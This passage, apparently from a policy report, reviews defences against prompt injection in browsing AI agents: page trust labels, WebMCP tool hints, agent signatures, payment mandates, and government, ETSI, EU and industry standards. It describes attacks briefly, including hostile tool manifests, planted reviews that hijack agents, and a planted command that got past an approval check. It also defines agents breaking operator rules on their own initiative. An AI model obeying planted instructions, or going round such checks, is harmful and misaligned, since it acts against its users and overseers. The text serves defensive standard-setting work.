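In SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for page labels. An operator adds two attributes to the page's HTML: `data-ifc-integrity`, which marks an element as trusted or untrusted, and `data-ifc-readers`, which lists who may receive its content. An unlabelled element takes the label of the nearest labelled element that contains it, so one attribute can cover a whole section of reviews. Nikolić and colleagues need only the integrity label for masking, and they hope that website developers and standards bodies will adopt such markings.

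HTML reserves attributes beginning with `data-` for a site's own scripts, so a public standard would probably need new names. It would also need a default for unlabelled content. SPIDES trusts such content on trusted sites. Distrusting it would be safer, but would hide most of the web from agents until site operators had labelled it.

The labels also have to reach the software that enforces them. Many agents never receive the HTML, and Zverev and colleagues had to modify Playwright, a browser automation tool, to preserve the labels when converting a page to an accessibility snapshot.

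Finally, a standard would need a rule about who may set a label. In SPIDES an inner label overrides an outer one, so anyone who can change the page's code can mark their own text as trusted. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised third-party component could do this, but leave the problem to existing web defences. It matters for a standard because many sites let outside scripts write into their pages.

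Labels could be useful long before most sites adopt them. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic, and established organisations run most of those domains.

### Site maps for agents

ceLLMate's agent sitemap describes requests instead of text, so that the browser can tell an order from a search and apply the limits the user has approved. A standard version would have to specify where the file is kept, how to describe requests that differ only in their contents, and how an agent learns that the site has changed.

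The Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, has begun a related effort to let website operators publish machine-readable policies for AI agents. Such a policy would state what the operator permits, whereas ceLLMate's map helps the user's browser restrict the agent. Either would constrain a hijacked agent only if software outside the model enforced it.

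### How WebMCP offers tools to agents

WebMCP has far more industry support than page labels or site maps. Microsoft and Google are developing it together (Brosset, 2026). A page registers "tools", which are JavaScript functions with a name, a plain-language description and a defined set of inputs. The earphones shop might register one tool that searches the catalogue and another that adds a product to the basket. The agent then calls a tool instead of looking for the right button. In a simpler, declarative version, the operator adds descriptions to an existing HTML form.

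Chrome is running an origin trial of WebMCP, a public test in which sites sign up to use an unfinished feature. Yoav Weiss, who commented on the design's public review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), is deploying WebMCP on many Shopify storefronts, with tools that search the catalogue, manage orders and look up store policies. Dominic Farolino, one of the Google engineers behind the proposal, cites developers' studies in which using WebMCP was three to eight times cheaper and four to five times faster than operating the page.

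Tools with defined inputs resemble the functions Baya needs, but Baya protects an agent only if the agent finishes writing its program before calling any tool. Gemini in Chrome sends the model all of a page's tools at every turn of its planning loop, according to a participant in a June meeting of the group developing WebMCP (W3C, *WebML CG Teleconference*, 2026). The model therefore keeps reading text from the site while it decides what to do.

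### The injection risks in WebMCP

In guidance for agent developers published on 9 June, Google Chrome (2026) describes two ways to attack an agent through WebMCP. In a malicious manifest, a hostile site hides instructions in a tool's name, description or parameters. In a contaminated output, an honest site's tool returns text that an attacker wrote, such as a user comment.

Google's companion guidance for websites (Google Chrome, 2026), updated on 1 September, offers three labels for tools. An operator can add `untrustedContentHint` to a tool that returns outsiders' text, `consequentialHint` to one that books travel or transfers money, and `readOnlyHint` to one that changes nothing. Other origins cannot use a tool by default, but the operator can list those that may. The guidance recommends keeping each tool's output below 1,500 characters.

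The untrusted label applies to a whole tool, whereas SPIDES labels individual elements. If one tool returned both the earphones' price and their reviews, the operator would have to label both as untrusted or neither. The acting model also still reads the labelled text. Google recommends that agent developers use spotlighting on labelled output and explain the label in the model's instructions. It lists the second measure as a deterministic guardrail, but the defence is probabilistic because a model can fail to follow its instructions.

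Google's other advice gives firmer protection. The company recommends that agent developers reject tool responses above a set length, limit the agent to origins relevant to the task and confirm actions with the user. It also recommends scanning tool descriptions and outputs for injections, and having a second model compare each planned call with the user's request.

All three labels rely on the site's honesty, and a hostile site can describe a purchase as read-only. Google tells agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly state otherwise, but on a hostile site the attacker writes both. The WebMCP specification states that there is "no guarantee" a tool does what it declares, in a passage quoted by the team behind Safari's engine, WebKit, and reproduced in Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*. The Model Context Protocol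 (MCP), Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to tools, has had similar hints since March 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2026) reports five separate proposals for adding more.

### Where WebMCP stands at the W3C

*WebMCP*, a draft specification from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, states that it is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. Anyone can join a community group, and the W3C does not endorse its reports. In June the group began moving WebMCP to a working group, which can produce standards, and asked for reviews of the specification's architecture, privacy and security. The privacy and security reviews were still unfinished on 20 August, according to the W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* minutes for that day, though a draft threat model was circulating.

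Apple formally objected to the proposal in the second week of June, according to *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026). The WebKit team argues that if agents struggle with a page, the operator should improve its HTML and accessibility information, which would also help people. Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* lists security, privacy and duplication among Apple's concerns and says it is very unlikely that all the main browsers will ever support WebMCP in its current form. Mozilla has been more receptive, and in October Google was changing the design to win Mozilla's support.

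The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews how new features fit into the web, is divided. In an August call with members, Farolino argued that agents already mix data between sites without WebMCP, so the problem should be solved elsewhere. One member, Matthew Atkinson, accepted the point but warned that building agent features into browsers before solving their security problems would make matters worse. Farolino replied that no interface offered by a web page can stop an agent from typing private information into the wrong site.

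Farolino is right that those protections have to be in the agent or browser. But WebMCP also adds text that users do not see. A person watching the screen might notice a strange comment but could not notice a strange tool description.

On 26 October the TAG published an interim comment. It sees value in WebMCP but fears a "web for agents" whose functions people and screen readers cannot access. Some members want the declarative version completed first, though developers have shown little interest in it. Farolino wrote in August that sites had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and declarative ones about 20,000 times, but the minutes of a call that week give the declarative figure as a couple of million. The TAG had not finished its full review, which it said was taking longer than usual partly because WebMCP raises wider questions about agentic browsing. It plans a separate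 document on those questions, and the extra time will let it consider Mozilla's revised position.

### Proving which agent is visiting

Site operators also want to know whose agent is visiting. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's core technical standards, set up a working group called Web Bot Auth. In the group's starting design, an agent's developer publishes a public key and signs the agent's requests with the matching private key. Site operators can check the signature to confirm which developer's agent sent the request and that nobody has altered the signed parts. OpenAI was an early user of the method, for its ChatGPT agent.

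Signatures protect sites from impostors. A shop can admit a known agent while blocking an unknown scraper, and it can report misbehaviour to the company that runs the agent. But signatures don't prevent prompt injection. If instructions hidden in a review hijack the agent, the harmful order still comes from the genuine agent and carries a valid signature.

Identification could also help some attackers. Hostile sites can already show planted text only to visitors that look like AI agents, and with a signature they would know exactly which agent was visiting. But an honest shop could use the same signature to require an extra confirmation from the user before accepting an agent's order.

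### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies need to know what the user authorised as well as which agent is acting. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records the user's authorisation in digitally signed statements, called mandates, that a shop and a payment company can check.

If the user is present, they approve a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A hijacked agent cannot change the order afterwards without invalidating the signature. But it can put the wrong earphones in the basket beforehand, and the user has to notice the mistake before approving. If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance, setting conditions such as the kind of product and a maximum price. As with ceLLMate's spending limits, a hostile review could still steer the agent to the wrong product within those conditions.

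The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token tied to a registered agent. A thief who steals the token should find it hard to use elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still pay with its own token. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses signed requests like those of Web Bot Auth to show merchants that an agent is approved, but a hijacked agent would still appear approved.

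Mandates can also provide evidence in a dispute, because they record what the user agreed to. But they offer no protection if a hijacked agent can avoid them, which it can do as long as the shop also accepts an ordinary checkout with a saved card. They also do not cover harms that involve no payment, such as posting a login code or deleting a project.

### What happened to Content Security Policy

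Nikolić and colleagues compare page labels to Content Security Policy (CSP), which also relies on website operators to give browsers security information. With CSP, an operator lists the sources from which a page may load scripts and other content, and the browser blocks the rest. This limits the damage if an attacker inserts code into the page.

Three Mozilla researchers, Sid Stamm, Brandon Sterne and Gervase Markham, described CSP in 2010, and Firefox supported it from 2011. The W3C made the second version a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, in December 2016.

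Early adoption of Content Security Policy (CSP) was poor. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), a study by Google researchers led by Lukas Weichselbaum, found CSP on about 1.7 million of more than a billion hosts, or less than 0.2%. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 94.68% were ineffective, and 99.34% of hosts using CSP got no benefit from it against injected scripts. Many operators had listed a popular outside domain as safe without knowing that attackers could run their own code through it. By 2024, just under a fifth of sites had CSP, according to the HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac*, though not all of those policies are necessarily effective.

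*Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to track 10,000 popular sites over time, and also surveyed site operators. Many of the operators had given up on Content Security Policy (CSP) because it was complex, without realising that it also had simpler uses that were easy to adopt.

Trust labels may be easier to write than a CSP, since an operator marks its own page and does not have to predict what outside scripts will load. But labeling mistakes are harder to find. A CSP that is too strict visibly breaks the page, and operators can first run it in a mode that only reports violations. If an operator forgets to label a review as untrusted, the page looks normal and agents work as usual until someone exploits the gap.

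### Why operators might or might not add labels

Content Security Policy (CSP) protects an operator's own site and visitors, yet it still took years to spread. Operators have less incentive to label page content as trusted or untrusted, because the labels take work to add and mainly protect another company's agent. An operator may also have a reason to label dishonestly. For example, a shop that earns money from sponsored listings might prefer agents to treat them as trusted.

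OpenAI has already asked website operators to do similar work for agents by improving their accessibility information so that Atlas could use their pages more reliably. Zverev and colleagues compare labels to accessibility information, but websites' record on accessibility is not encouraging. In 2025 the accessibility organisation WebAIM found detectable failures on 94.8% of the million home pages it tested. Atkinson also told the TAG that some developers were already filling accessibility attributes with text meant for agents, which can make pages worse for people who rely on screen readers.

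Operators are more willing to do work that brings in customers. People from PayPal, Rakuten and the shop-software company Shopware joined the WebMCP group in the summer of 2026. A shop that writes a tool for its reviews can add `untrustedContentHint` with little extra effort, so labels may spread faster as part of WebMCP than as a separate security measure. Search Engine Journal already tells site owners that preparing a site for agents now includes making it safe for agents to use.

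No browser maker or major site operator appears to have committed to the page labels that masking and SPIDES need. Google's hints for tool output are the closest any browser maker has come, but sites and agents can both choose whether to use them. The hints would not label the review on the shop's ordinary page, and an agent that reads the page would still see it.

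## Government guidance, formal standards and law

As of December 2026, none of the main American, British or EU texts on AI security requires browsing agents to pass a prompt injection test. The American and British texts are voluntary. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act are binding, but neither mentions prompt injection, so how they apply to browsing agents is partly open to interpretation.

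### What American agencies have published

Most of the American work takes place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance but does not regulate companies. CAISI, the NIST centre that helped run Gray Swan's competition, began by asking for advice on how to secure agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026.

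The request covers models with hidden backdoors, models that misbehave without an attacker, and hostile data such as indirect prompt injections. CAISI asked how well developers can restrict an agent's tools and data, require approval for consequential actions, undo unwanted actions, and make models resist injection. It also asked what model developers should tell the companies that build agents on their models, and whether publishing some of that information could help attackers. The request imposes no duties, and NIST (2026) said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

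CAISI published an overview of the answers in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Most respondents thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to give practical guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

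CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the first strand will produce voluntary guidelines, and the third will include security evaluations that consumers can use to compare products. These evaluations could provide a common test, which AI companies' system cards lack.

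### Agent identity and access

Another NIST centre, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), builds example systems from commercial products and writes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project on how organisations can identify their agents and control what they do.

The February paper asks which controls prevent injections and which limit the damage afterwards. It also asks how to apply least privilege (giving a program only the access it needs) when nobody can fully predict what an agent will have to do. The proposed project would record where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that access rules could take their origin into account. SPIDES does something similar, but Booth and colleagues have not yet specified any labels or rules.

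Many of the existing standards under consideration control access to accounts and services. One is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. If an agent with permission to send email follows a planted instruction to send a message, that message is still within its permission. OAuth can therefore limit the damage from an injection but cannot detect it.

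The project will start with agents used inside organisations, for example to manage calendars or write software. It leaves agents from untrusted outside sources, and those that serve the public or individuals, for later. The first guide could therefore help a company that lets its staff use a browsing agent, but it would be of little help to a shop deciding which customers' agents to admit.

Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports more than 600 formal responses to the paper. NIST has since published posts on the subject, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). One NIST post based on the responses finds that many of the weaknesses in agents' access controls have troubled identity systems for decades. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project was still collecting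 comments in November and had not reached the practice guide stage.

### Control overlays and other recent drafts

NIST's work on control overlays is closer to a checklist an auditor could use. An overlay adapts the security controls catalogued in NIST's SP 800-53 to a particular use. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for overlays for several kinds of AI system, including separate ones for single agents and groups of agents.

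NIST's work on the overlays has been slow. It had hoped to issue a public draft of the first one in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published only an annotated outline, for predictive AI rather than agents. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the two agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either.

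NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) gives some idea of what an agent overlay might look like. It assumes that an organisation already uses the SP 800-53 controls for moderate-impact systems. Those controls include least privilege and limits on information flow, but penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is required only for high-impact systems. If the agent overlays start from the same assumption, NIST will have to add adversarial testing explicitly.

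An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Older documents keep their original wording, so a search for American guidance has to include both terms.

In October, the centre, under its new name, worked with two security agencies to publish *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, preserving evidence and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them.

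The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures without instructions from the operator or an attacker. An agent that evaded a spending limit could meet this definition if it acted on its own initiative, but not if it acted because of a planted review. Organisations that adopt these practices therefore still need a separate procedure for injections. To tell the two kinds of incident apart, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read.

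NIST's newest text on attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft published on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. Its five authors include a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute. The draft defines terms and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks against agents and includes a new index of them. A shared vocabulary would make test reports easier to compare, but the draft is a reference work and does not set a pass mark.

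NIST also appears to expect that no defence will be permanent. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that applies the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says its proof supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### British advice on containing an injection

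David C, in his article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), similarly advises organisations to limit the effects of an injection and accept that some risk will remain. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate that risk. He also warns buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a customer's review, a shopping agent could do only what the reviewer could do, so it could not use the buyer's saved card.

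Applied strictly, this rule would stop an agent from buying anything after reading a single review. SPIDES relaxes the rule by letting the user approve the purchase, and masking avoids the problem by keeping the review away from the acting model. The rule is a good starting point, but a useful shopping agent needs one of these additions.

David C also recommends logging enough data to detect an attack while the attacker is still refining it, which may mean logging the model's full input and output. Repeated failed calls to a tool could be an early sign of an attack. But if the browser is publicly available, an attacker can test attacks on their own account, as Zenity did with Comet. The victim's employer would see none of those attempts, so the vendor is in a better position to notice them.

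International guidance supports the same approach. In November 2023 the NCSC, the American agency CISA and partners from other countries published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. They advise developers to restrict the actions an AI system can trigger, apply least privilege and choose secure default settings. Neither these guidelines nor David C's article is binding.

### Formal standards from ETSI and ISO

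David C bases his recommendations on TS 104 223, a technical specification from ETSI, one of Europe's three recognised standards bodies. ETSI published it in April 2025, building on a voluntary British code of practice. The specification contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal, and ETSI has since developed it into a European Standard, EN 304 223.

The specification is firmer than the American texts because it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, design it to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and test its security before release. The provisions on human oversight cover whether people can supervise the system and judge its output, but do not list actions that need approval.

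The ETSI standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it leaves much to the developer's judgement. A browser maker could test an agent with a fixed list of old attacks and report that it had carried out security testing. The BrowseSafe++ experiment showed that such a test can make a vulnerable agent look safe.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a process for identifying and reducing risks, in which an organisation could sensibly record the threat of prompt injection. But an organisation can have a good process and still release an agent that follows instructions injected into an online review, so an auditor assessing the agent's security also needs evidence from tests of the agent itself.

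### When the AI Act applies to a browsing agent

The AI Act's main cybersecurity duty applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The others are intended for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Shopping is not on the list, so a browsing agent is not high-risk merely because it can buy things with a saved card.

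The classification depends on the intended purpose as well as the technology. If a company sells an agent for reading job applications and ranking the applicants, the agent will normally be high-risk. If an employer assigns this work to a general browsing agent, the Act can treat the employer as the provider, with the duties that normally fall on the system's maker. Instructions hidden in a CV would be a risk to such an agent.

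Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A planted instruction plausibly fits that description, but the article does not prescribe a defence or an acceptable attack success rate. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Companies that deploy a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary skills and authority.

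The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A recruitment agent released in December 2026 therefore does not yet have to meet Article 15.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying systemic risk, to conduct adversarial tests and protect the models against cyberattacks. Some browsing agents use these models. But the tests are meant to find large-scale risks, and they need not show that a particular browser with particular permissions can resist prompt injection.

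### When the Cyber Resilience Act applies

The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more browsing agents, because it applies to most software products sold in the EU, whatever their purpose. A downloadable browser or a commercial browser extension would normally be covered. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work, which could include the servers that run a browser's assistant. A cloud browser that users reach only through a website is harder to classify and may fall outside the Act.

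The Act exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. The developers of a free agent framework might therefore have no duties under the Act. A company that built a commercial browser with the framework would be responsible for the finished product, including the parts it did not write.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. If a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also report severe security incidents, and these duties cover products already on the market.

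Most of the disclosures about browsing agents would not have triggered the duty to report a vulnerability, which applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. Zenity and LayerX attacked test accounts to demonstrate flaws. Evidence of malicious use may be hard to find in an agent's logs.

The design duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks, choose secure default settings, limit its exposure to attack and reduce the effects of incidents. They will also have to test its security regularly and provide updates. The duty to reduce the effects of incidents could support many of the measures already described, such as blocking access to local files or restricting the sites an agent can use.

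The Act's ban on releasing products with known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to prompt injection, because every current browsing agent relies on a model that an injection could mislead. If that weakness alone counted, no such agent could be sold. It would be more workable to apply the rule only to specific faults, such as the one that let an address open local files in Comet after Perplexity's first fix. The Act ties its design requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, which supports this narrower reading, but its text does not settle the question.

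A high-risk AI system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's essential security requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The risk assessment must still cover threats specific to AI. For a recruitment browser, one well-designed set of injection tests could therefore support compliance with both laws.

### How the texts compare

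The table compares the texts on four measures that have direct counterparts in the research on browsing agents.

| Text | Separating untrusted input | Least privilege | Human approval | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's request for information | Asks how to manage untrusted data | Cites it as an established practice | Asks about approval for consequential actions | Asks how to assess an agent's security |
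| NCCoE concept paper | Asks how to track the sources of data | Asks how to apply it to unpredictable agents | Asks how to link approvals to a person's identity | Not covered |
| David C's article for the NCSC | Suggests marking data, but not relying on it | Recommends reducing privileges when the model reads outside text | Not covered | Not covered; recommends monitoring |
| ETSI specification | Requires checks on data and inputs | Requires permissions to be limited to what is needed | Calls for human oversight | Requires security testing before release |
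| AI Act, high-risk systems | Requires measures against manipulated inputs where appropriate | Not stated as a separate rule | Requires human oversight | Requires testing, without specifying attacks |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not stated as a separate rule | Requires access control and limited exposure to attack | Not covered | Requires regular security tests |

The texts agree most on limiting what a system can access or do, and the experiments support this. But the texts don't specify how narrow a permission should be, for example whether it should cover all of GitLab or only comments on one issue.

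The texts are much less precise about separating untrusted input. None of them requires developers to treat a customer review on a trusted shop's page differently from the price beside it. A developer could filter the whole page for suspicious phrases and argue that this probabilistic defence counts as checking the input.

On human approval, CAISI mentions consequential actions but does not define them, and the AI Act requires human oversight but not approval of each action. A vendor could respond by adding more confirmation prompts. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a vendor could satisfy a rule that only counted prompts and still have a check that seldom works. The AI Act warns about over-reliance, which gives regulators a reason to examine how people respond to the prompts.

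The testing provisions do not specify how many attempts an attacker gets, whether the attacker may adapt to the defence, or whether to count results by attempt or by scenario. They also set no minimum task completion rate. Because these details determine the result, two developers could both comply and publish figures that are not comparable.

### How voluntary guidance can become binding

Procurement is the quickest way to make a voluntary standard binding, because a buyer can write it into a contract without waiting for a new law. For example, a hospital or ministry could require a browser supplier to follow the ETSI specification and also set the number of attacks to test. The contract would oblige the supplier to provide those measures to that customer, but the supplier might build them into the product for everyone to avoid maintaining two versions.

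US federal agencies must protect their systems with controls from SP 800-53. NIST says organisations may use as much or as little of its AI overlays as they like, so a finished agent overlay would not automatically bind private companies. But an agency could require it for its own systems and those of its contractors. For browsing agents, this possibility will remain largely theoretical until NIST publishes the overlay.

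The EU mainly uses harmonised standards to set out the technical details of legal requirements. The European Commission asks a standards body to write the standard. Once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the requirements it covers. The maker can still prove compliance another way, so the standard is formally voluntary.

The Cyber Resilience Act lists browsers as "important" products. Their makers may generally assess their own compliance only if they apply a harmonised standard, an equivalent specification or a suitable European certification. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor. ETSI has been drafting a standard for browsers, and what it includes about agents could influence products more than any American guidance published so far.

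An ordinary European Standard does not have this legal effect, so meeting ETSI's EN 304 223 does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two recognised standards bodies, have a joint committee drafting standards for the Act, including one on cybersecurity. Delays in that work were one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

The presumption of conformity covers only the risks that a harmonised standard addresses. If the browser standard deals with scripts, updates and certificates but not with instructions hidden in page text, following it will not show that the agent is secure. The manufacturer would still have to assess that risk, with little official guidance on how much testing is enough.

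## Industry control lists, certification and the form a requirement could take

Public standards and laws leave most details of testing and approval to the developer. Companies that buy and sell agents therefore also use private documents, from free lists of risks to certificates that vendors pay for.

### OWASP's lists and its verification standard

In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a well-known ranking of web security flaws, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and the reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. One of the ten risks, Agent Goal Hijack, covers prompt injection. The list describes risks and mitigations but sets no level that a product must reach. LatticeFlow, an AI assessment company, has turned it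 into 41 controls that can each be evaluated as pass or fail.

OWASP calls its Top 10 lists awareness documents and provides detailed checks in a separate text, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. The standard, a project founded by Jim Manico, contains 191 requirements at three levels. The first level is for every AI system, and OWASP recommends at least the second for most systems in production. Companies can use the standard for their own reviews, give it to an auditor or cite it when they choose a supplier.

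The requirements are fairly precise. At the first level, an April 2026 draft of one chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires assessors to verify that the software running an agent blocks irreversible actions, such as financial transfers, "until an explicit human approval is received and verified". At the second level, the approval request must show the full details of the action, including the recipient and amount, and the software must accept each approval only once. Access decisions must come from ordinary software, never from the model.

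The numbering in AISVS changed before version 1.0, so a contract should cite the final text. According to Beard, in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, the final version still requires human approval for high-impact actions and requires developers to screen the output of MCP tools for indirect injections before the model reads it. Beard works for LRQA, which sells this kind of assessment.

### Meta's Rule of Two and the Coalition for Secure AI

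Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much shorter. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not act alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. In Meta's example, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details has to ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit. A research assistant that browses freely would run in a sandbox without the user's logged-in sessions.

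An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by reading the open web first and then giving up external communication before it opens a company's internal systems. Anyone who knows what an agent can access can apply the rule, but Meta names no outside assessor. Meta also warns that the rule does not replace least privilege, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it.

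The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose founding members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 2025 paper, *Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems*, calls for human control and accountability, strict limits on what an agent may do, and enough monitoring to verify its behaviour. These principles support many of the defences researchers have tested, but they are too general for an assessor to use to pass or fail a browser.

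### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 offers buyers an outside check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched the scheme in 2025. In July 2026 the company sent the Financial Stability Board its *Response to Consultation*, along with the text of that month's release of AIUC-1.

AIUC's certificate has just over 50 requirements, several of which concern prompt injection. Vendors have to filter inputs in real time, detect attacks and restrict what the agent's tools can do. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" adopt and others that it "may" adopt. Vendors "should" conduct "comprehensive adversarial testing at least quarterly", but no control sets a maximum attack success rate. They "may" require "human approval for sensitive tool operations", so a shopping agent could apparently earn the certificate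 without asking before each purchase, as long as it met the other controls, such as a cap on transactions.

Auditors accredited by AIUC review the vendor's evidence. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter between annual audits, according to Zeltser in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

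Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides which product, tools and data to put forward. A certificate for a company's customer service agent would not cover the company's browser. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate does not show that a bank has configured a particular system safely.

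### Requirements on design

Anyone writing a standard for browsing agents has to decide what kind of evidence to demand. The standard can require a particular safeguard, test result or way of working.

A design requirement might state that untrusted content may not influence a payment without the user's approval. An auditor can inspect the software and try to make a payment that breaks the rule. The case for this approach is that a deterministic safeguard still works after an attack has fooled the model. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, argues in the announcement of its latest edition (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) that developers should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put "enforceable controls" around what it can access and do. Michael Bargury of Zenity takes the same view there. Responses to CAISI's request for information also offer some indirect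 support, since most respondents wanted to adapt established security principles, and CAISI had cited least privilege as one of these.

The main danger is that a rule can make one architecture compulsory just as better ones appear. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has published a control under which untrusted input "MUST be validated before it is passed to a GenAI model". The developer must block or clean any input found to contain an injection. The April draft of AISVS similarly required detection rules or a classifier, according to the blog post *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026).

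These rules favour filtering, which adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten. Read literally, the FINOS control would require the developer of a masking agent to filter the reviews that the quarantined model reads, even though that model cannot act. A developer with a weak filter and no isolation would also comply. SPIDES appeared in October 2026, so a standard that listed approved defences a year earlier would have left it out.

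A safeguard can also fail even when it is present. The same blog post describes an attack that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in March 2026 on an agent made by Snowflake, a data company. The agent was supposed to ask a person before it ran risky commands. A planted instruction bypassed this step with a command written in a form that the checking software did not inspect. An auditor who confirmed only that the approval step existed would have passed the product.

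People in the approval studies blocked some harmful requests, but they approved enough of them to show that a rule requiring approval should also specify what the user sees and how often the agent may ask. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that the Rule of Two's approval option shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". That is too sweeping, given the harmful requests that people did block.

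### Requirements on test results

A standard could instead set a maximum attack success rate and leave the design to the developer. A company could then use masking, SPIDES or something new, and buyers would see evidence that the product works. VentureBeat recommends a similar approach to procurement, in which security leaders ask every vendor for attack success rates on each kind of system the agent operates, commission independent attacks before deployment, and treat missing figures as a risk.

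A limit on how often attacks succeed means little unless the standard also defines the attacker. If the limit were 5% of tasks, all seven models in the BrowseSafe++ experiment would have passed against the original injections and failed once an automated attacker could revise them. If a standard kept using the set of attacks from its first edition, passing would become weaker evidence of security as developers trained against those attacks.

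A standards body could update the attacks regularly, keep some secret and let testers adapt them to each product. This would cost more, and results from different years would no longer be comparable. The body would also need to set a minimum task completion rate.

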